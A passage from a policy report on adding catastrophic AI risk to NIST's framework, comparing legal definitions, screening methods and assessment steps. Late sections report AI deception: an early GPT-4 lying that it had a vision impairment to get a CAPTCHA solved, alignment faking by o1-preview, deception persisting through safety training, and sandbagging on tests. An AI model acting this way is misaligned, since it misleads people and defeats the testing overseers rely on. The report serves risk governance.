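Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit every year. The audits begin in 2028 under a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor can see the unredacted versions of what the company publishes. An auditor could therefore compare a public risk report with the private one, as METR did with Anthropic's, without relying on the company's voluntary cooperation. The auditor's main job is to check whether the developer complied with the law, and the audit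 need not determine whether the developer accepts too much risk.

### How NIST's guidance could gain force

The state laws give NIST some indirect influence over developers by requiring each large developer's framework to describe how the company incorporates national standards. If NIST published a procedure for catastrophic risks, these companies would probably have to explain how they used it or why they did not.

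State incident-reporting rules could make voluntary federal guidance binding more directly. California and New York can designate a federal guidance document as an alternative to their own reporting rules if it is at least about as strict and is meant to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that chose this option would then violate state law if it failed to meet the federal standard.

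From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review each year which models and developers the law should cover, taking into account similar thresholds in federal guidance. The review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so the figure of 50 people will stay unless the legislature changes it.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates "systemic risk" from general-purpose models. It defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and has a significant effect on the EU market, either through a model's wide reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products other companies build on it.

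The EU AI Act sets no minimum number of deaths or minimum cost for a systemic risk. Widespread discrimination could therefore be a systemic risk under the Act without killing anyone, but not a catastrophic risk under California law. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the regulated category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws.

The final version of the EU's Code of Practice, which developers may choose to follow, appeared in July 2025. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is only for providers of models with systemic risk, and does not cover the AI systems built on them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks:

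- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

Companies are also expected to look for other systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives examples including major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. The March 2025 draft had made it optional to look for risks to fundamental rights, but companies are again expected to do so. However, only the four named risks need an assessment in every case.

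For each risk, the company estimates its likelihood and severity and decides whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process until every identified risk is acceptable. This is stricter than only publishing a framework, because the company has to reach a conclusion about each risk. But under the Code, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, each company writes its own framework for keeping risks acceptable, so two companies could still reach different conclusions about equally dangerous models.

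A signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. The signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

Published safety frameworks are now common to the EU and the three states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus around them, even though the US federal government has opposed state regulation. The EU and the states agree on procedure but still differ on which harms a framework must cover.

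### China's general framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is the closest foreign equivalent to the AI RMF. It is national guidance for many kinds of AI and organisation, written by the standards committee TC260. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, from 2024, describes its approach as based on "the notion of risk management". Version 2.0 followed in September 2025, with guidelines for each stage of an AI system's life, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

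Version 2.0 discusses catastrophic risks in more depth than its predecessor. It warns of losing control over knowledge and capabilities related to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Extremists could obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up outside documents before it answers. One proposed countermeasure is to exclude sensitive weapons data from training.

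That countermeasure suits China's many open-source models, which the new version also covers in more detail. Developers can control what a model learns before release, even though they cannot filter requests once people run it on their own computers. The countermeasure is weaker against the retrieval problem, because a model that never learned a dangerous fact may still find it in a document.

The framework treats loss of human control over advanced AI as a separate danger from the spread of weapons knowledge. The two can call for different responses, because removing weapons data does little to stop a model from resisting its operators, and keeping a model obedient does not prevent a terrorist from using it.

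China's text covers weapons and loss of control alongside ordinary harms, including employment and other social effects, which shows that a government can address both in one general framework. It does not define a catastrophe by a number of deaths. The text itself does not show how far Chinese organisations have changed their practices in response.

### The United Kingdom's approach

The United Kingdom does not appear to have a law that defines catastrophic AI risk. Its most prominent statement is the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU agreed to at a summit hosted by the British government in November 2023. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional, but sets no threshold for what counts as catastrophic. The United States and China both signed it, so they have at least agreed that such harm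 is possible.

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments obtained pledges from 16 AI companies to define the point at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. The pledge is similar to NIST's advice on stopping work, but it also requires each company to say in advance where its limit lies. Each company still chooses its own limit, and no regulator enforces the pledge.

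The British government's AI Security Institute tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities without a legal definition of catastrophic risk, but its findings do not oblige developers to do anything.

### Three federal proposals in the United States

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original bipartisan FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill focused on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models, and its duties depended on the developer's size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains. It would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for these models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

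The bill grew out of a longer draft called the Great American AI Act. That draft's definition of catastrophic risk did not require the harm to come from a single incident, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. An event could also count as a critical safety incident under the draft without involving actual harm. But the draft exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less, some of which have basic duties under the state laws.

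Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and there are now two stronger proposals. On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared all three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing any advanced model. Such a licensing system depends mainly on which models count as advanced, because a company would need approval even if nobody had yet found a catastrophic risk. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as formalising what the Trump administration already does.

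The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) set out their plan on 19 November. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and public use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

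The draft would also let the government's AI testing centre require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Regulators could use this power before anyone had shown that a particular model was dangerous. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt work by emergency order would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

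### The definitions compared

| Text | Term and threshold | Causes or dangers covered | Who is bound | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | "Catastrophic risk": more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Help with weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model; evading control | Developers using over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents; annual audits in Illinois |
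| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | "Systemic risk": significant effect on the EU market, no number of victims | Four named risks, plus others to health, safety, security, rights and society | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Assess risks and reduce them to an acceptable level; report to the AI Office |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Catastrophic risks, no numerical threshold | Weapons knowledge; loss of human control | Nobody by law; guidance for many organisations | Suggested safeguards, such as removing weapons data from training |
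| UK declaration and pledges | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", no numerical threshold | Deliberate misuse and unintended harm | Nobody by law; companies that made the pledge | Set a limit for severe risk and stay below it |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Catastrophic risk from the most advanced models | Dangerous advanced models | Frontier developers | Undergo independent evaluation; no binding federal safety standards |
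| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Advanced models as a class | Dangerous advanced models | Developers of advanced models | Obtain approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | Models that fail government standards or seem unacceptably dangerous | Unsafe models, unintended actions and overly rapid growth in capabilities | Frontier developers | Accept government testing; meet standards; obey any limits on growth |

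### From 50 people to 10 million

Bostrom and Ćirković's upper marker for a global catastrophe is 10 million deaths, about 200,000 times the threshold of 50 people in the state laws. The gap is even wider than that because the states also count serious injuries toward the 50. The upper marker for financial losses is $10 trillion, 10,000 times the states' $1 billion threshold.

In state law, "catastrophic" usually means something much smaller than it does in research on global catastrophic risk. Some researchers consider even a disaster that kills 10,000 people too small to be a global catastrophe, but that toll is far above the state thresholds. In California, New York and Illinois, a train crash that killed or seriously injured 51 people would count as catastrophic if an AI model deliberately caused it after evading its developer's control.

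The threshold is a minimum, so the state laws also cover a pandemic that kills millions if it has one of the listed causes. A low threshold is also practical, because test results that show a model giving expert help with a pathogen matter whether the likely attack would injure 60 people or 60 million. A regulator that waited for proof of the larger danger might act too late.

The disadvantage, as with the open-ended top level of NIST's impact scale, is that an attack that injures 60 people and a pandemic that kills 10 million fall into the same category. California allows but does not require developers to use several tiers of thresholds, which could separate the two.

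The difference also affects how people read risk estimates. A company's estimate of "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 should be at least as high as its estimate of *global* catastrophic risk from the same causes, and probably much higher. Comparing it with a forecast that AI will kill a tenth of humanity would be misleading. The similar terms add to the confusion, since the federal Act of 2022 uses "global catastrophic risk" and the states use "catastrophic risk".

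### Which definitions cover correlated failure

The state laws mostly do not cover correlated failure. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same frontier model to rank emergency patients. A faulty update then makes the model rank some very ill people too low, and 200 of them die over the following month.

The number of deaths is well above the threshold, though lawyers could argue about whether one update that causes deaths in many hospitals is a single incident. Either way, the risk of such a failure would fall outside the definition, even if 200,000 people died, because the model did not help with a weapon, commit a listed crime or evade anyone's control.

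The list of causes also excludes some deliberate attacks. An attack on many power companies would clearly count if a model carried it out without meaningful human oversight, but not if criminals closely directed the model, even though the damage might be as great.

Dropping the single-incident condition, as the Great American AI Act did, would allow harms that accumulate across many places to be counted together. If a model stole small sums from millions of people in separate thefts, the combined losses could then pass the $1 billion threshold. The hospital failure would still not be covered if the list of causes stayed the same.

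The EU's definition fits correlated failure better because it covers harm that spreads from a model to the products built on it. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also consider the number of users when it decides whether a model below the computing threshold belongs in the regulated category. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market, and this count is a rough measure of how many organisations could fail together.

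Even so, a systemic risk has to be specific to a model's most advanced capabilities, and a developer might argue that the hospital failure came from an ordinary software fault that any model could have. The Code's wider list supports treating the failure as a systemic risk because it includes major accidents and threats to critical sectors, but those risks are not among the four that every provider must assess.

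China's framework addresses the mechanism more directly. Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, lists "defect propagation via model reuse" among the framework's risks, meaning that a flaw in one model can reach many products. The entry appears alongside misinformation and cyberattacks under the risks of using AI. It is not limited to catastrophes, so it would cover the faulty hospital update whether the update killed 200 people or none.

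## Where in a framework would catastrophic risk go, and to whom would it apply?

To add catastrophic risk to the AI RMF, NIST would have to decide how to define it, where to put the text, and which organisations should do the extra work. These decisions are partly independent. For example, NIST could adopt a broad definition and still ask only a few developers for a full assessment.

Three imaginary organisations help show the differences. A frontier developer sells access to a general-purpose model. A hospital network uses that model in all 40 of its hospitals to rank emergency patients, summarise records and order drugs. A firm with 30 employees has built a hiring tool on the same model to sort job applications.

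### Defining the risk by size, scenario or cause

A definition by size sets a threshold of harm, such as the 50 deaths or serious injuries in the state laws. A definition by scenario lists particular dangers, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Barrett and colleagues mainly used a different method in their 2022 guidance, which lists factors that could lead to catastrophic consequences for society:

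- correlated failures across critical infrastructure or essential services
- harms that build up or compound across society, including the same bias against a large share of the population
- many high-impact uses or misuses beyond the intended one
- the ability to help improve the most advanced AI systems, which could then improve their successors
- badly specified goals, such as a short-term measure that stands in for a long-term aim

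Suppose water companies in 12 countries use the developer's model to decide how much disinfectant to add. After an update, the model's doses are slightly too low, and 20,000 people die of infections over several months. The table shows whether each definition covers this failure.

| Definition | Does it cover the failure? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths | Yes, if someone foresees the deaths | The developer may not know that water companies use its model |
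| More than 10 million deaths | No | It leaves out disasters that no government would ignore |
| Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | No, because this was an ordinary fault | It omits any danger that the drafters did not think of |
| The same list plus infrastructure failure | Yes | The drafters have to add each new danger themselves |
| Factors that make severe harm possible | Yes, as a correlated failure in an essential service | Some factors fit almost every general-purpose model |

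Factors are the best starting point for an assessment because people can often observe them before anyone is hurt. The developer could ask its large customers what they use the model for, even if it could not estimate how many people a fault would kill. Scenarios are more useful for designing tests, and size for deciding which risks matter most.

Barrett and colleagues did not fully solve the problem of distinguishing harms by size. They added their factors to the "High" level of the impact scale in SP 800-30, which also includes major financial loss to an organisation as an example. The "Very high" level is for several severe or catastrophic effects at once. A developer could therefore give the same rating to its own near-bankruptcy and to a pandemic, unless NIST added a higher level.

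Global reach would be a poor threshold for starting an assessment, because tests of a model cannot show how far an outbreak would spread. A US agency would also struggle to justify leaving out a disaster that killed two million Americans but did not cross the border.

Worldwide harm is within NIST's scope, because NIST already includes "the planet" among the things that AI can harm, and Congress has defined global catastrophic risk in law. NIST could start the assessment at serious harm to a country and make global harm the top level of the scale. Organisations then wouldn't have to prove that a danger was global before investigating it.

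### The fit with trustworthy and responsible AI

The AI RMF's stated goal is to help organisations manage the many risks of AI and to promote trustworthy and responsible AI. The government has kept these aims while changing its vocabulary. The web page for NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program*, updated the day after the president's order, gives a mission that begins with strengthening trust in "super intelligence".

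Catastrophic risk fits easily under "responsible". NIST borrows an international definition of social responsibility, under which an organisation is responsible for the effects of its decisions on society and the environment. NIST also treats sustainability as a core concept, and defines it as meeting present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. A global catastrophe could leave future generations unable to meet their needs.

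Catastrophic risk fits less easily under "trustworthy", because a model could give a terrorist advice that is reliable, private and well explained. The table lists four characteristics from NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) and the dangers they could cover.

| Characteristic | What it could cover | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Errors in unfamiliar settings, especially those that cause the most harm | Accurate advice on making a weapon |
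| Safe | Loss of control, since NIST recommends being able to shut down or modify a system | Misuse, if the developer considers only lawful uses |
| Secure and resilient | Theft of a model, and infrastructure that cannot fail safely | Harm from a system that works as designed |
| Accountable and transparent | Failure to disclose severe risks, since NIST suggests adjusting disclosure when lives are at stake | Whether the risk is acceptable |

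NIST could therefore cover much of the subject by explaining in the Playbook how each characteristic applies to catastrophes. The main gap is correlated failure, because organisations usually judge these characteristics one system at a time.

The OCC (2026), a US bank regulator, similarly tells bank examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because AI can change risks that banks already manage, such as operational and credit risk. This works well for banks, which have established risk categories and examiners who check them. But an organisation using the AI RMF has no examiner, and could take "safe" to mean safe for its own customers.

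### New characteristics for misuse and alignment

In 2022, Schuett and Anderljung proposed adding a characteristic called "Misuse/Abuse" to cover cases such as someone using a drug-discovery system to identify new toxins. The March 2022 draft mentioned only "unexpected or adversarial use" in its passage on resilience, and they thought a more explicit heading would encourage organisations to take misuse seriously.

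NIST did not add the characteristic, but the resilience passage in version 1.0 does mention "abuse or misuse". Misuse fits awkwardly there because resilience is mostly about whether a system can withstand a shock or recover from it, whereas a drug-discovery system can suggest a nerve agent without breaking down.

Schuett and Anderljung's guiding principle on alignment would cover a different danger, that a system does something nobody intended. They expected organisations to find it easier to align a system with its users' or operators' intentions than with human values. But a model that perfectly followed its user's intentions would help a terrorist too, so an alignment principle limited to intentions would also need guidance on misuse.

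A further disadvantage of adding a characteristic for catastrophic risk is that NIST advises organisations to balance the characteristics against one another, and accepts that some will matter less in a given setting. A developer could therefore conclude that a gain in accuracy was worth some extra catastrophic risk. This would undermine NIST's advice to treat catastrophic risks as a limit and stop work when they are present.

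### What belongs in the main text

Barrett and colleagues drew up criteria for deciding what NIST should include in version 1.0 and what should wait. They recommended including a piece of guidance only if it appeared to meet all the criteria. These four are especially relevant to catastrophic risk:

- **Actionable and clear:** reviewers and test users find it easy to understand and use.
- **Small and tractable:** a few people can draft and revise it without a long period of testing.
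- **Modular:** NIST can drop one part and keep the rest.
- **Low downside:** it should remain usable for ten years, without people using it in ways that do more harm than good.

"Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management" found in a preliminary analysis that guidance on four subjects met many of its criteria. These were identifying misuse, including catastrophic-risk factors in assessments, protecting human rights, and reporting risks. The paper recommended leaving a profile for general-purpose AI until later. It suggested that NIST also wait to consider how to measure whether a system's behaviour matches its designers' goals, how general the system is, and how far it could contribute to its own improvement.

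Their examples show why the ten-year test matters. In 2022 they listed BERT, GPT-3 and PaLM among cutting-edge systems. An updated list from August 2024 named GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. If the main text had depended on such examples, it would have been out of date within two years.

NIST has committed to a formal review of the AI RMF by 2028, and a revision is already under way. It planned to consider comments on the Playbook twice a year. A lasting rule, such as "consider whether many essential services could fail together", therefore fits better in the main text, while examples that change belong in the Playbook.

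Some of the postponed work may now be easier. METR and Anthropic have estimated how much AI speeds up AI research, so NIST would no longer have to start from nothing in measuring how far AI can contribute to its own improvement.

A line in an impact scale fits the criteria better than the other possible additions to the main text, because it is small and NIST could remove it without rewriting anything else. The AI RMF has no standard impact scale, so NIST would have to add one or refer users to a revised version of the scale in SP 800-30. The line would remind the developer to consider a catastrophe but would not explain how to test for one.

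### A profile or a separate document

A profile can include those methods and address the companies that need them. NIST has written Cybersecurity Framework profiles for problems that affect many industries, such as ransomware, so a profile does not have to be about a single sector.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) is an example of a profile for developers, written at UC Berkeley to supplement the AI RMF. It is mainly for developers of large, state-of-the-art models. It applies to developers of any size, including those that release their models for download or use them only internally, because anyone with access to a model could misuse it. Companies that build products on these models would use only a few parts of the profile, most of them inexpensive.

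Profiles can multiply as the technology changes. In February 2026 a UC Berkeley team published another, a 67-page profile for AI agents, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). A company that built an agent on a general-purpose model might need parts of both, as well as NIST's Generative AI Profile. If NIST wrote a profile on catastrophic risk, it would be more helpful if it explained which parts replaced or repeated existing advice.

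NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure would suit the hospital network better. Sheh and Stanley (2026) want the profile to help operators choose safeguards and then explain their requirements to developers. The examples in their concept note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, include controls that fail safely and an AI bill of materials, which lists a system's components. The network could use such a list to check whether its backup tool used the same model as its main one. The concept note does not mention catastrophic risk.

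A separate document gives specialists still more room. NIST is taking this approach with its draft on measuring uplift, which it can revise without reopening the whole AI RMF. However, developers are likely to open such a document only if they already suspect a catastrophic risk, so the main text would need at least a sentence referring them to it.

### Who should look further

With a screening step, the hiring firm would not have to do the same work as the developer, and some companies have asked for one. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2022 comment by the software trade group BSA, which wanted NIST to suggest questions for identifying "consequential" systems, such as whether a system could cause significant physical or psychological injury.

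NIST already suggests giving higher initial priority to systems that are trained on personal data or whose outputs affect people, though it adds that other systems can still affect safety. This ranking has the same weakness as ITI's proposal to separate human-facing systems from others, so NIST would need a different way to screen for catastrophic risk.

| Screen | When the answer is available | What it could miss | Which of the three it would select |
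|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Before training | A small model specialised in a dangerous subject | Developer |
| Capability tests | During or after training | Dangers that nobody tested for | Developer, if the model does well on a dangerous task |
| Breadth of use | At the design stage | A specialised system that can do great harm | Developer |
| Number of dependants | Mostly after release | A dangerous model with few users | Developer, and perhaps the hospital network |
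| Role in critical infrastructure | When an organisation plans to use the model | Weapons advice from an ordinary chatbot | Hospital network |

**Training compute** is the simplest screen, and the state and EU laws already use it. A developer can estimate it before training a model, but it does not measure what the model can do. A fixed threshold also covers a growing number of ordinary models as computing becomes cheaper. NIST could raise the threshold as the industry record rises, but a model that could help make a weapon would drop out of the category when competitors trained larger ones.

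Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but they need experts, and results may arrive after the company has spent most of its money. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Barrett and colleagues recommend looking for early signs of dangerous abilities in smaller models, when it may be easier to respond. A developer could use a compute threshold to decide when to start these tests.

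**Breadth of use** separates general-purpose models from specialised tools. In their 2025 profile, Barrett and colleagues sort AI into a few large general-purpose models, the products built on them, and small-scale or stand-alone specialised systems. They expect most systems to be easy to classify, and they exclude the specialised systems from the profile. That may be reasonable for a profile on general-purpose models, but using the same criterion to screen for all catastrophic risks could exclude a drug-discovery system that identifies toxins.

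**The number of dependants** shows how far a fault could spread, although a developer may be able to count only its direct customers. Under a simple count, a million people who use a chatbot for recipes would also matter more than 12 water companies. Schuett and Anderljung suggested considering whether people can choose to avoid the system's effects, which would help here because people can stop using a chatbot much more easily than the public water supply.

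**A role in critical infrastructure** matters because of what happens when the system fails. Pendleton and colleagues compare a bank whose AI model fails and sends a customer an unnecessary fraud alert with a water company whose AI control system fails and leaves the pipes dry. The OCC similarly suggests that banks may classify AI by its possible consequences, the authority they give it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. In its example, a simple program that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps to draft internal documents.

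By that reasoning, the hospital network should look more closely at the model's role in ordering drugs than at its summaries of records. The network would not have to repeat the full assessment for every use.

If the government adopted ARI's proposal to make AI a critical sector, the frontier developer would meet the infrastructure test even if no hospital or water company used its model. ARI defines the sector to include frontier models, data centres and specialised hardware, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026).

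No single screen is enough, so a sensible rule would require a closer look if any one of them gave a positive result. This would produce more false alarms than requiring several positive results, but spending some staff time on false alarms is better than missing a danger that could kill people. The compute, capability and breadth screens should apply to the underlying model. Otherwise the hiring firm would trigger them simply because it had bought access to a powerful model.

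### Who fills in the assessment

NIST expects developers and deployers to share responsibility, but it recognises that each may lack information the other has. Developers often do not know how customers will use a system, and deployers may not realise their use adds new risks. Without a clearer division of responsibility, each could assume the other had assessed the risks.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that an organisation take on a task if it has the necessary information or ability, or has substantially more of either than others in the supply chain. The table applies this rule to the hospital network.

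| Question | Who should answer | What they should pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model help make a weapon or evade human control? | Developer | The test results, with details that could help an attacker removed |
| What would happen if the model failed in all 40 hospitals? | Hospital network | The reliability and notice of updates that it needs |
| Has anyone changed the model enough to make old tests unreliable? | Whoever made the change | What they changed and what they tested again |
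| Which other essential services depend on the model? | Developer, with help from its customers | The number and type of services |

Barrett and colleagues also include organisations that have the *opportunity* to develop the ability, so a developer cannot avoid responsibility by employing nobody who understands biology. A frontier developer could hire biologists, so it would still have to answer the question about weapons.

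The developer should address catastrophic risk before release, especially if it plans to let people download the model, because it cannot recall downloaded copies. Barrett and colleagues therefore advise developers to release such models in stages before making them downloadable.

Deployers also need the developer to cooperate. A network of 40 hospitals may be a valuable enough customer to get answers about the model, but the hiring firm probably isn't. Developers should therefore publish basic information for everyone instead of waiting for requests.

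NIST has not settled how to divide responsibility after an incident. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed coordination and responsibilities across developers, deployers and users among the matters that still needed clarification. If a hospital network's model began to order dangerous doses, the network might notice first, but only the developer could warn all the other hospitals using it.

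### New work for the three organisations

The next table shows how the choice of place would affect each organisation if NIST added no separate screen.

| Place | Hiring firm | Hospital network | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New trustworthiness characteristic | Explain why it does not apply | Assess it, with limited knowledge of the model | Assess it and balance it against other characteristics |
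| Notes on existing characteristics | Read them, with little to do | Check that the system can fail safely | Consider misuse and loss of control under "safe" |
| Line in an impact scale | Choose a lower rating | Rate a failure in all 40 hospitals at once | Rate possible catastrophes, without a method for testing |
| Profile for frontier developers | Nothing | Read the developer's results | Do almost all the new work |
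| Profile for critical infrastructure | Nothing | Do most of the new work | Answer operators' questions |
| Separate guide to testing | Nothing | Nothing | Run the tests, if it chooses to use the guide |

Adding a line for catastrophic risk to an impact scale, together with the two profiles, would give the developer and the hospital network detailed advice while requiring very little of the hiring firm. It would also avoid making catastrophic risk a characteristic that companies can trade against accuracy or privacy.

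The hiring tool still has some relevance to large-scale harm. Barrett and colleagues count correlated bias among their factors, and many hiring tools built on one model could reject the same applicants. The developer is better placed to test for this than a firm with 30 employees.

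## What would the guidance ask an organisation to do, step by step?

NIST has not written a procedure for assessing catastrophic risk. The two most developed drafts are Barrett and colleagues' general guidance, published in 2022 and revised in February 2023, and their 2025 profile for general-purpose models. Both follow the four functions of the AI RMF, so NIST could adopt parts of them with little rewriting. The profile has nine high-priority steps, which its users should treat as a minimum.

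To test the 2022 guidance, Barrett and colleagues sent drafts privately to reviewers and asked them to fill in a form. The questions included whether the draft was clear enough to use, whether people might misapply it in harmful ways, and whether it was good enough to be a "minimum viable product". They published the questions but not the reviewers' answers.

Barrett and colleagues took comments on the profile from companies, civil society, universities and government. They also applied the draft retrospectively to foundation models and published that test separately. A retrospective test can show whether people can follow the steps with the information available, but not whether a developer under commercial pressure would have decided differently.

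### Map: uses, misuses and scenarios

A company planning a new frontier model would first list what people could do with it, including things the company does not intend. Barrett and colleagues suggest brainstorming, reading about similar systems and looking at how competitors use theirs. The company may also find products worth selling this way.

The list of misuses includes accidents, such as a nurse relying on the model for a calculation it often gets wrong, and attacks, such as a criminal using it to write malicious software. For each misuse, the staff record whether someone would be attacking the model or using it to attack something else. The two need different safeguards. For example, better security makes the model harder to steal but does not stop a paying customer from asking it about nerve agents.

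Product, security, policy and ethics staff would take part. For general-purpose models, Barrett and colleagues would add social scientists and historians, who may notice dangers in how a system interacts with society.

The company would identify possible uses of the model at the design stage and possible misuses at every stage until it retires the model. It would repeat the exercise at major milestones and at least once a year. Barrett and colleagues also want developers of large models to look again after training, because such models often develop abilities that nobody planned.

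Such a list can influence decisions. OpenAI described several possible misuses of GPT-2 in 2019, and Barrett and colleagues think this work informed which uses of GPT-3 OpenAI later prohibited.

The staff would then turn the list into scenarios. Barrett and colleagues tell them to look beyond the most likely ones, and to keep a scenario on the risk register even if nobody can yet measure its risk.

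They also suggest asking whether any answer would change if the assessment covered more than a year. For example, a power company might use the model only to advise its engineers in the first year after release, but five years later have too few engineers left to run the grid without it. An assessment that stopped after one year would leave this out.

Finally, the company would decide in advance which events should make it reassess the risk. Between them, the two documents suggest these triggers:

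- a safeguard does not work as expected
- much more powerful AI or computing becomes available earlier than expected
- someone finds a new ability in the model, perhaps by prompting it differently
- a critical system narrowly avoids an accident

Writing the triggers down early makes it harder for managers to explain away an awkward event when a release date is close.

### Rating how bad each scenario could be

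In their 2022 guidance, Barrett and colleagues use the five impact levels from NIST's SP 800-30. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Level | Harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Negligible | A chatbot misspells a customer's name |
| Low | Limited, such as a minor injury or small loss | A faulty answer costs a customer $50 |
| Moderate | Serious, but with no deaths or life-threatening injuries | A hospital postpones routine operations for a week |
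| High | Severe or catastrophic, such as a death or major financial loss | A wrong drug dose kills a patient |
| Very high | Several severe or catastrophic effects | An attack shuts down hospitals and power stations across a country |

Barrett and colleagues kept NIST's wording for "Moderate" but recommended that NIST change the words "serious" and "significant", which they thought placed the level too close to "High".

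The main addition is the list of factors that could make a harm catastrophic for society. Several of these factors, which describe how harm can build up unnoticed, come from work by Richard Mallah and the Future of Life Institute. The examples are again illustrative.

| Type of risk | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Many users or copies of a system act in the same way | Thousands of farms follow one model's advice to plant the same variety of wheat, and a single disease destroys the harvest |
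| Accumulated | Small harms add up over time | Each false health story misleads a few readers, but after several years many people ignore real warnings |
| Accrued | An event that is unlikely soon becomes likely over a longer period | A fault has a 0.1% chance each month of causing a national blackout, and so about an 11% chance over ten years |
| Latent | Nothing goes wrong at release, but conditions, uses or abilities change later | A model gives safe medical advice until clinics start using it in a language it handles badly |
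| Compounding | Harm occurs only in combination with another problem or unusual condition | A dam's control system misjudges the water level only when a sensor breaks during a flood |

An ordinary test of one system can miss all five kinds of risk, and each needs a different check. Testers can look for correlated risks by giving many copies of the system the same difficult cases. Assessing accrued risk requires calculating it over the system's whole working life, and assessing accumulated risk requires recording small harms over several years. A developer can look for latent risks by testing again whenever the system's use changes, and for compounding risks by deliberately breaking another component during a test. The categories overlap, so one danger may need several of these checks.

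The 2025 profile adds factors that matter more for the newest models, including a model's ability to manipulate or deceive people, act in pursuit of a goal, cause physical harm directly through a robot, and recognise when it is being tested. Barrett and colleagues expect greater harm when more factors are present, especially if they interact. They have not yet provided a scoring system, so two teams could identify the same factors but choose different ratings.

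After this rating, the guidance suggests estimating the possible deaths or years of healthy life lost. The estimate would distinguish a scenario that kills 2,000 people from one that kills 20 million, since both could be rated "Very high".

### Measure: testing the model

The company would next test whether its model could contribute to the worst scenarios. Under the profile, red-teamers test an early version before the developer has finished adjusting its behaviour, because later training can hide some of the model's abilities. They then test the final version, because the later training can also introduce weaknesses.

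Barrett and colleagues cite Anthropic's advice that experts need to spend a total of more than 100 hours probing a model in a single subject, and quote a warning that shallow testing can give "a sense of false assurance". If the developer plans to let people download the model, the testers should try to remove its safeguards by training it further, since anyone with the files could do the same.

Barrett and colleagues recommend using outside testers as well as the company's own staff. One of their examples is a test of an early version of GPT-4 by the organisation now called METR. The test revealed behaviour that a set of exam questions would not have. The model needed a human worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. The testers had told it to gain power but not specifically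 to lie.

Other experiments show why good test results may not be enough. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that OpenAI's o1-preview could pretend to be aligned during testing. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained models to deceive and then could not remove the behaviour with standard safety training. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues judged that methods for studying a model's internal workings were not yet good enough to rule out such hidden failures, so they want developers of frontier models to keep these failures on the risk register.

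### Manage: limits, release and stopping

The developer would compare the results with limits it had already set. The profile has developers set these limits under Map 1.5, before testing begins. Otherwise, a developer could see the results first and then choose limits that its model would pass.

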